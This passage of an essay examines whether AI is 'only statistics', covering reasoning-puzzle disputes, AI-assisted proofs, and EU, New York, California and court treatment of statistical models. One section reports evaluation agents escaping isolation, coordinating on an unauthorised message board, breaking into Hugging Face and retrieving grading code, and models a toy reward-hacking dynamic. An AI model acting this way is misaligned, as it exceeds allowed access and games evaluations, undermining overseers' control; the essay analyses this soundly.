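Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen objected to Apple's use of a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple's team had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible, and had counted the models' failures against them. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, quoting one model's statement that it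 would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and the largest towers. They replied that the models were making wrong moves, not just leaving moves out, and that with 8 disks the first error came at about move 40. They also considered a program that solves this puzzle poor evidence of reasoning, because such programs are common in training data.

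Claude's error rate per move must have risen as the tower grew, because the number of moves alone does not explain the collapse. If Claude solved the 5-disk puzzle 99 times in 100 and every move carried the same risk of error, it should have solved the 8-disk puzzle about 92 times in 100.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found partial support for each side. Gemini easily solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, so the size of a puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around 8 disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

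Later work changed the system around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked for one move at a time, repeated each question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, and discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. In a simplified case, each response is right 99 percent of the time, all wrong responses agree, and the votes are independent. A system that asked once per move would then almost certainly make a mistake within 500 moves. If an answer must lead by four votes, the wrong one wins about once in 96 million moves, and the system completes the puzzle without error about 99 percent of the time.

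The people who divided up the task supplied some of the skill behind this result. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to identify more precisely what goes wrong inside a model. Researchers give the model the best strategy and have it state the position after every move, so they can distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move that the model recorded incorrectly.

Apple's study exposed a real weakness in the models of early 2025. It could not show that statistical systems in general are unable to reason, and its conclusions were limited to current models. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, and that would not mean they cannot reason.

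### Proofs that no training text contained

Testing whether an LLM can discover something is hard because the answer may be in its training data. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) addresses this by making models unlearn a well-known method and then asking them to reinvent it. One small model had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network by repeatedly choosing the nearest place not yet dealt with. Its reasoning included this step but rejected it because it resembled a method for another problem. Without feedback from a program that checked their attempts, models produced shorter and less varied answers from round to round, and some answers attributed the failures to the test.

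An unsolved problem has no answer for a model to unlearn. In his talk about justaism, Aaronson joked that ChatGPT had offered to help with the Riemann hypothesis and then admitted that it was still open. By November 2026, the hypothesis had been proved with AI.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula overestimates the number by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for numbers up to x is always less than √x · ln(x)/(8π) once x is larger than a few thousand. This limit is about 550 at one million.

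Another result that month concerned multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and decades of research had reduced this to about n^2.37. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that on November 24 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the three exponents give 1 billion, 13 million and 5.6 million steps.

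OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper added that no possible method can do better, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed the exponent.

These results refute one part of the capability claim, that statistical systems cannot discover anything new. One counterexample is enough because the claim covers every such system. The matrix result is especially clear because many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have given the wrong number.

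People chose the problems, and a proof checker is a program with fixed rules, not a statistical model, so a defender might argue that they deserve some of the credit. But a checker can only accept or reject a step that something else has proposed. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI's help, and it is harder to say how much of that discovery was the AI's.

AI systems can reason, if reasoning means finding a chain of valid steps to a conclusion that nobody knew. Their success at proofs is compatible with the failures on disks and planets, because the models were different and an error in a proof can be found and corrected before anyone relies on it, while Apple's test counted the whole answer as wrong after one bad move. The proofs do not show that AI reasons equally well where nobody can check the steps.

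Whether AI systems understand is still an open question because people mean different things by "understand". If it means being able to use an idea correctly in new situations, there is now strong evidence that AI systems understand some mathematics. Bender and Koller use the word to mean grasping what a speaker intends to communicate about the world, and a theorem about matrices is little evidence of that. The proofs have even less bearing on consciousness, since nobody has shown that finding a proof requires any experience. The proof of Fermat's last theorem that Armer's critic demanded would likewise test a machine's ability, not whether it has experiences.

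### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious counterexample to the agency claim occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, LLM-based programs that carry out tasks on computers, could find and exploit security weaknesses. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

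OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), describes another incident on July 19. Five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

The agents' behaviour is evidence against the second half of the agency claim, that statistical systems cannot act against their users' wishes. OpenAI had wanted the agents isolated and had not asked them to attack another company, but they escaped their isolation and attacked one. As Lovelace saw, a machine can carry out its orders and still do something that the person who gave them did not want. The evaluation did ask for hacking, so the agents' behaviour is weak evidence about what an ordinary chatbot will do.

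METR's finding about the agents' motive is less certain than its finding about what they did, because investigators can count messages and intrusions but have to infer a motive. Claude gave a mistaken account of its own arithmetic, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on what a model writes about itself.

A defender of the agency claim can still say that the agents had no real goals and only produced text that their training had made likely. An invented example shows why this offers little reassurance. An agent can either work on its task directly, which earns an average reward of 0.6, or first find out how the scoring works, which earns 0.9. It starts by choosing each option half the time. Each training step raises an option's score if its reward exceeds the agent's current average and lowers it if the reward falls short. The change is proportional to that difference multiplied by the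 probability that the agent chooses the option. The softmax formula then turns the scores into new probabilities. After one step the agent looks into the scoring 54 percent of the time, and after twenty steps 89 percent.

Nothing in this calculation represents a desire. If developers then block the agent's usual way of finding out about the scoring, and training has also rewarded it for getting around obstacles, the agent may look for another way. An observer can test for this by changing the circumstances and checking whether the system still reaches the same result. A system that passes this test has a goal in the same sense as a thermostat, but has many more ways to reach it. Nobody has established that OpenAI's agents came to behave as they did in exactly this way, but the example shows that fitting numbers to data can produce such behaviour.

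Effective isolation, limited access to passwords and human monitoring for unauthorised messages protect against an agent that steers towards a harmful result, whether or not it wants anything. Aaronson's distinction between what AI does and whether it truly thinks applies here too. Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whether or not the agent had goals in a fuller sense, but that matters for other questions, such as whether an agent can deserve blame or whether people owe it anything.

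## Legislators decide whether statistics counts as AI, 2021 to 2026

A law on AI has to define AI, and a company can escape the law by showing that its product doesn't meet the definition, so "it's only statistics" becomes a legal argument. The European Union's AI Act is a good case for studying this argument because governments recorded what they wanted to change in the definition and why.

### How statistical approaches left the EU definition

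The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Center for Data Innovation's *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) quotes the original definition of an AI system. It covered software that could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and that was developed with a technique listed in an annex. The list included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

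The proposal placed most of its demands on high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and scoring creditworthiness, so using a listed technique did not in itself create many duties. Even so, the list attracted criticism within days. Christofides, in *The EU wants to regulate statistics*, pointed out that a car's anti-lock brakes already have to pass strict inspection, and asked why it should matter whether they use statistical approaches. Another blog post, Minimize Regret's *AI Regulation* (2021), welcomed the list because "It includes everything".

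Many governments thought the definition of AI was too broad. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of comments from 17 member states, records their objections. Estonia said the definition covered every product based on data analytics and much that people consider "just IT". Portugal called it circular because it defined AI as whatever used AI techniques, and said the annex listed practically every technique. Slovakia doubted that any true AI system used only the statistical methods on the list, and asked for an example. In a second set of comments, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland feared that the definition would cover ordinary automated processes.

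Poland and Czechia specifically asked for statistics to be removed from the definition of AI. Poland wrote that statistical techniques belong to data science and are not AI techniques. People who say "AI is only statistics" start from the opposite premise, that the two are the same, but either argument can leave a loan model outside the scope of the law.

Czechia argued on empirical grounds that statistical models and regressions "do not pose similar risk" to more complex autonomous systems based on machine learning. This is plausible for loss of control, since a regression cannot break into another company's computers, but much less plausible for unfair treatment. The mortality tables in the *Manhart* pension case were simpler than a regression, and using them still amounted to discrimination.

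In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which then chaired meetings of the Council of the EU, circulated a new definition of AI in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It added a requirement that a system work out how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". Slovenia said this was meant to exclude traditional software that people do not normally regard as AI. The draft kept statistical approaches in its annex.

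Czechia took over the Council presidency in July 2022 and became responsible for drafting. The Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reported that "a large number" of governments still found the definition too broad, partly because it might include simple software. Governments could restore the Commission's text, keep the current one, limit the definition to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, or limit it to machine learning alone. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the presidency used the outcome of that debate to write its next draft. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* reported that the draft refocused the definition on machine learning and knowledge-based approaches.

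The governments adopted that version as their common position in December. In its press release, the Council of the EU (2022) said the purpose was to distinguish AI from simpler software. BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers' organisations, had praised the Council's choices on the definition a week earlier.

In this case the argument demonstrably changed a legal text. Two governments asked in writing for statistical methods to be removed, many others complained that the text covered simple software, and the presidency cited those complaints when it proposed the options. The record does not show how much the point about statistics contributed beyond the general fear of regulating all software.

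These governments did not make the oversight claim either. Czechia objected to listing credit scoring as a high-risk use partly because a proposed consumer credit law already covered it. Under that proposal, a borrower assessed by automated means could ask for a person to intervene, receive an explanation and contest the decision.

### One loan score under each version

The final Act of 2024 has no annex of techniques. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, an introductory paragraph, lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make this inference possible. The recital also excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

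The bank's logistic regression from the beginning of this history, fitted to past loans marked as repaid or defaulted, shows what the changes did.

| Version | Is the regression an AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Yes | The annex lists both statistical approaches and supervised machine learning. |
| Council draft, November 2021 | Very probably | It must also learn, reason or model, and fitting weights to data is a form of learning. |
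| Council position, December 2022 | Probably | Statistical approaches are gone, but the regression still learns from marked examples. |
| Final Act, 2024 | Probably | It derives its weights from data, and recital 12 names learning from data. |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Disputed | The guidelines count supervised learning as AI but exclude some systems connected with logistic regression. |

Deleting the word "statistical" did less than the word's opponents may have hoped, because a fitted regression is also machine learning. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) later raised doubt about whether such a regression counts as AI. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the guidelines in July.

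The guidelines describe supervised learning as learning from examples paired with the correct output, and cite spam filters trained on labelled emails and fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions. The loan regression fits this description. But under the heading of mathematical optimisation, the Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It reasons that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing, and treats many years of use as a sign of this.

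Lawyers and journalists read the passage differently. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector and especially banks had requested. The Commission had justified the exclusion by saying that the systems adjust themselves to compute more efficiently, not to change how they make decisions. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, argued that a regression that helps decide who gets public benefits does change how decisions are made, so it remains within the Act.

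The narrower reading better fits the Commission's own examples because neither is used to judge people. One is a weather model that approximates cloud physics, and the other is a satellite network that predicts traffic to allocate its capacity. The banks' reading better fits the remark about many years of use, but length of use is a poor test of risk because a lender can misuse an old method as easily as a new one. If banks did obtain the passage, as Bertuzzi's report suggests, they obtained an ambiguous sentence in non-binding guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

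The Commission's other examples are also hard to reconcile. It counts search and optimisation methods among knowledge-based AI, but excludes a chess program that searches through moves and rates positions by fixed rules. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, so MYCIN would qualify. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the draft, found no obvious logic behind what was included and excluded.

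The rule about people defining the formula creates a stranger boundary. Suppose the analyst fits weights of 1.04 for each missed payment and 0.49 for each existing debt, while a rival lender chooses 1 and 0.5 from experience, much as Dawes recommended. An applicant with two missed payments and three debts scores 3.55 with the first lender and 3.50 with the second. The lenders would refuse nearly the same people, but the rival's formula falls outside the Act because people alone defined it.

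If the regression counts as AI, the bank has to manage its risks, document it, keep logs and arrange for people to oversee it. If it doesn't, the bank avoids those duties but still has to obey the laws on discrimination, consumer credit and data protection. The SCHUFA case was about data protection law.

The definition also changed from "human-defined objectives" in the 2021 proposal to "explicit or implicit objectives" in the final Act, which bears on the agency claim. The Commission explains that people may deduce implicit objectives from a system's behaviour, and that these objectives may arise from its training data. A thermostat has a goal in a similar sense. A company therefore cannot exempt its product from the Act by arguing that the product has no desires.

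The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its definition of an AI system and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the original text, most duties for hiring and credit systems apply from 2 August 2026, and systems already in use by then are largely exempt until their makers change them significantly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2027 at the latest, without changing the definition. The Council and the Parliament were still negotiating in April 2026, but had agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material (Council of the EU, 2026).

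### New York City names statistical modelling

By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". An employer that screens applicants with a logistic regression therefore can't avoid the law by calling the method statistics.

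The law requires an independent audit no more than a year before the tool is used, a public summary of the results and advance notice to applicants. The auditor has to compare selection rates. If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 50 and 30 percent, and the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish 0.6 and keep using the tool. Other laws determine whether that ratio is acceptable.

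For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools.

Other employers may use these tools and consider themselves exempt. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a regression's score and an interview equal weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply. This is the old defence that a program "only advises". Outsiders cannot easily check it, because only the employer knows how it weighed the score.

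The city did little to check. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 at the same companies. Naming statistics in the law closed one loophole, but employers could still use another.

### "Math, code, computers" in American politics

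The best-known American statement of the argument is Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, from June 2023. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested heavily in AI companies and stood to gain from lighter regulation. The essay describes AI as math, code and computers that people build, own and control. He wrote that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, and dismissed as superstition the idea that it might develop its own motives.

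This is the agency claim, and Andreessen concluded from it that governments should let companies build AI as fast as they can and rely on existing law to deal with people who use it for crimes. His toaster comparison fits this policy poorly, since the law requires manufacturers to make toasters safe. "Controlled by people" is also an engineering assumption that has to hold for each system, and it did not hold for OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

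California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, tested the argument's influence. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage.

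Some opponents complained that the bill regulated mathematics. It literally did, since it counted arithmetic operations, but its threshold excluded nearly all mathematics. By a common estimate, training a neural network takes six operations per parameter per training token. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of California's threshold. By the same estimate, fitting a loan regression with 20 weights to 100,000 past loans in ten passes takes about 10⁸ operations, or a billionth of a billionth of the threshold.

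Andrew Ng, whose investment fund starts AI companies, had a better argument against the bill. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. A motor manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb, so he wanted the law to regulate the bomb rather than the motor. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would have had to comply, also opposed the bill, while the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

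The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Newsom accepted part of Ng's argument but did not argue that AI is harmless because it is mathematics. A year later he signed SB 53, which again covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but mainly requires their developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

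The Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group formed to oppose restrictive AI laws, connects the two arguments in *AI as a Statistical Process*. It describes machine learning as a form of statistical inference, like the models that forecast elections or the weather, and concludes that laws should target outcomes instead of techniques. Its reasons are that applications vary too much for one set of rules, that regulators in each industry already know which errors matter there, and that restrictions on distributing models may violate the constitutional right to free speech.

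The Alliance accepts that automated models can directly cause financial or physical damage, and it wants the firms responsible to answer for it. Its main example is algorithmic trading, where firms are liable for what their programs do. But American financial regulators also require precautions before any loss occurs, and they did so long before critics called the idea of regulating statistics absurd. In 2012 a faulty trading program cost Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined the company for breaking a rule that requires brokers to have adequate controls in place before they trade. In 2011 US banking regulators had also issued guidance on testing and supervising banks' models, which they defined as methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories.

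In the US debates of 2025, opponents of AI laws relied less on arguments about what AI is and mostly argued that different rules in each state would slow American companies in their competition with China. Andreessen Horowitz continued to argue that government should regulate the use of AI and not its development. Herbosch recounts in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI in May, and that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. In December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

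The failed ban used almost the same definition as New York City. It covered computational processes derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", because a broad definition would have blocked more state laws. Critics of regulation wanted statistics left out of the definition in Brussels but wrote it in when they were in Washington. Both choices would have limited regulation, which suggests that these critics treated the boundary between AI and statistics as a means to that end.

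Montana did change its law, passing the Right to Compute Act in 2025. The act allows the state to restrict lawful private uses of computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Its sponsors based the act on rights to property and free expression. Those rights are a reason to protect computing even if it can be dangerous, so the sponsors' argument does not depend on the capability claim or the agency claim.

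### Rules for uses and rules for models

The most defensible argument in these debates is that law should govern what people do with a system, whatever method it uses, and for hiring and credit this is largely right. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit that accused it of programming its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. Such a rule involves no learning, so neither the EU's definition nor New York City's would cover it. A law against age discrimination covers it, along with any regression or LLM that does the same thing.

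Arkoudas, in *On AI Ethics and Regulation*, makes a fuller case for rules about specific problems. He lists disasters caused by ordinary software, including the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, and argues that AI has done far less damage. Like Domingos, he expects algorithms to be less biased than the people they replace. He would still restrict some uses of facial recognition and ban others. His examples support rules for particular industries, but they also show the value of checking products before people rely on them. Aviation authorities must approve aircraft software in advance, and after the crashes the public criticized them for not checking it carefully enough.

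Rules about how a technology is used work less well when the danger comes before any use, or when nobody can foresee the uses. A laboratory that stores smallpox has to keep it secure even if it never plans to infect anyone. Thieves can steal a model before its developer sells it, and a developer that releases a model's parameters for download cannot take them back. If the model can help people build weapons, punishing them afterward may be too late. Ng's motor does not raise this problem because it adds little to anyone's ability to make a bomb, whereas a sufficiently capable model might supply most of the expertise.

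The EU's own law moved in this direction. Under the November 2021 draft, putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. A year later the Council wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to such systems, and BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of them "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The final Act nevertheless has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and requires its developer to assess and reduce them. By the estimate above, Llama 3.1 would exceed this threshold but not California's.

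A count of operations is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models, as Newsom feared. Tests of a model's abilities would be a better guide, but a developer can run them fully only after training the model. A threshold at least indicates beforehand which developers should prepare. Herbosch proposes a few duties, such as keeping good documentation and making clear who is accountable, which would add little cost and help courts apply existing law. Those duties would be useful for both loan scores and LLMs, though documentation alone would not stop a dangerous model from getting out of its developer's control.

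The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer had used the agents. A law limited to uses such as hiring, lending or medical care would not have applied to the agents before the break-in. The EU's Act also exempts most research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

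## Courts hear the argument, 2016 to 2026

Judges usually consider a system after it has affected somebody, whereas legislators decide in advance which systems a law will cover. People who defend a system in court argue that it only supplied a number and a person made the decision, or that it contains only patterns and no copies of anyone's work. How much either argument helps them depends on the legal rule in dispute. They seldom argue that a system is exempt from the law because it is statistical.

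### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with three risk scores from COMPAS, the program in the Broward County dispute. All three were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

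According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis objected that he could not check the formula's accuracy because Northpointe treated it as a trade secret, that the scores described a group of similar offenders and not him, and that they took his sex into account. The State of Wisconsin (2016) replied in its brief that COMPAS had given the judge relevant information. In an earlier case, an appeal court had called the program "merely one tool available to a court". The prosecution was using the old defence that a program only advises.

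The Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. On secrecy, it pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests. But he still could not have seen how the formula weighted them. Those arrests would have added 6 points at half a point each, or 24 at two points each. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know which state's population the program had compared him with.

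The objection about groups had more effect, and it relied on the score being statistical. Northpointe's guide says that risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups, not of individuals. The corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and had a record of failing under supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

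The court therefore barred judges from using a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the offender can safely live under supervision. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Any report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies raise concerns that it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

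The court accepted the use of sex because men reoffend more often than women, and a formula that ignored this would misjudge both. In *Manhart*, accurate averages had not justified charging women more for their pensions. But Loomis had invoked his right to a fair procedure, not the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the court did not have to decide whether an accurate generalisation about men can still be unlawful discrimination.

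These restrictions are hard to enforce. The trial judge had mentioned the risk tools while ruling out probation, but later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them. The state Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the scores had carried little or no weight. A judge can sincerely believe this and be wrong, and a defendant cannot test it. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argued that written warnings would probably not make judges more sceptical, partly because most judges are not equipped to evaluate the tools. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

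### A score that lenders almost always follow

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks and other firms a score for how likely a person is to pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in court papers after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

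The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the reading that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made no decision if it only supplied a probability. The court said this reading would leave a gap in the law, because the bank would have to explain the decision without having the calculation, and SCHUFA, which had the calculation, would not have to explain it.

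The German court that referred the case to the CJEU had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that, when lenders rely so heavily on the score, calculating it is itself a decision. EU law prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Suppose 100 people with the same low score apply to each of two lenders. One lender refuses 97 of them without looking further. The other examines their income and bank statements and refuses 50. SCHUFA calculated the scores the same way for both lenders, but under the CJEU's test its score is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the court took its description of how lenders behave from the German judges, so SCHUFA can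 accept the test and still dispute the facts.

OQ's case went back to the court in Wiesbaden. The regional data protection regulator had decided in 2020 that SCHUFA's general description of its method was enough, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In late 2025 the court disagreed and ordered the regulator to act. According to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, SCHUFA must explain its procedure for OQ's particular score clearly enough for her to follow which data it used and how.

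Other applicants may be unable to prove that a score was the reason for their rejection, since they can't see how a bank made its decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem on 21 October 2026 in four cases brought by private individuals. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the deciding point is whether a firm makes its decision depend heavily on the score. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) explains that the judges made this easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows immediately, courts will presume that the score caused it.

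The same rulings also restricted the right to an explanation. A higher court in Dresden had required SCHUFA, almost routinely, to reveal the weights of its criteria. The federal judges set those rulings aside and sent all four cases back, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). A person can now demand a detailed explanation only once a score has had a noticeable effect on a contract. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to control one's data into a way of limiting damage afterwards. The objection is fair for someone who wants to find an error before applying for a flat, but the presumption probably helps a person who has already lost a flat more than a general right to see the weights would. The cases concerned requests from 2023 about an older scoring model, and a new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, so courts will have to decide how far the rulings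 still apply.

### Who rejected the job applicant?

Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. Employers use Workday's products to handle job applications, and Mobley alleged that the company's recommendation system screened people out by race, age and disability. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, Workday argued that employment discrimination laws did not apply to it because it was not the applicants' employer.

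The federal court in California dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley rewrite it. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law then filed a brief supporting his claims, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because it was plausible that they had handed over their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

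An employer who sets a spreadsheet to hide every applicant without a driving licence has alone chosen whom to exclude. If a vendor's model ranks the applicants and the employer never opens the bottom half of the list, the employer has delegated that choice. Both programs only calculate, so describing them that way doesn't distinguish the two cases. In 1988 Frank expected software makers to become liable as programs moved from assisting people to acting for them, and Mobley's case is an early test of that forecast.

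Mobley also relies on a rule about disparate impact, under which an employer can break the law by using a method that disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The rule concerns whom the method excludes, so Workday would gain nothing on this point by showing that its software has no prejudices or intentions. Domingos's argument that a formula cannot be racist or sexist would fail for the same reason.

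On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of a group of applicants. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says the group may include millions of people. They had sought different jobs at different companies, which may have used the recommendations differently, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that the court still thought the claims could be handled together at this early stage. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Workday had argued the law did not cover its screening of people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. All these rulings concern who may sue whom, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

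### A chatbot's words and the right to free speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, calling a system statistical made it harder to defend. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had caused his death. Her claims included wrongful death and product liability, which covers harm from defective products.

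The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech. It compared the chatbot's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company also argued that courts had repeatedly dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims over suicides, and that a ruling for Garcia would violate other users' right to receive what the chatbot produces.

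Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss the case on this ground. In the order, quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Her wording closely resembles the definition of a stochastic parrot. Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". The Free Speech Center reports that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", and allowed claims against Google over its alleged part in developing the technology.

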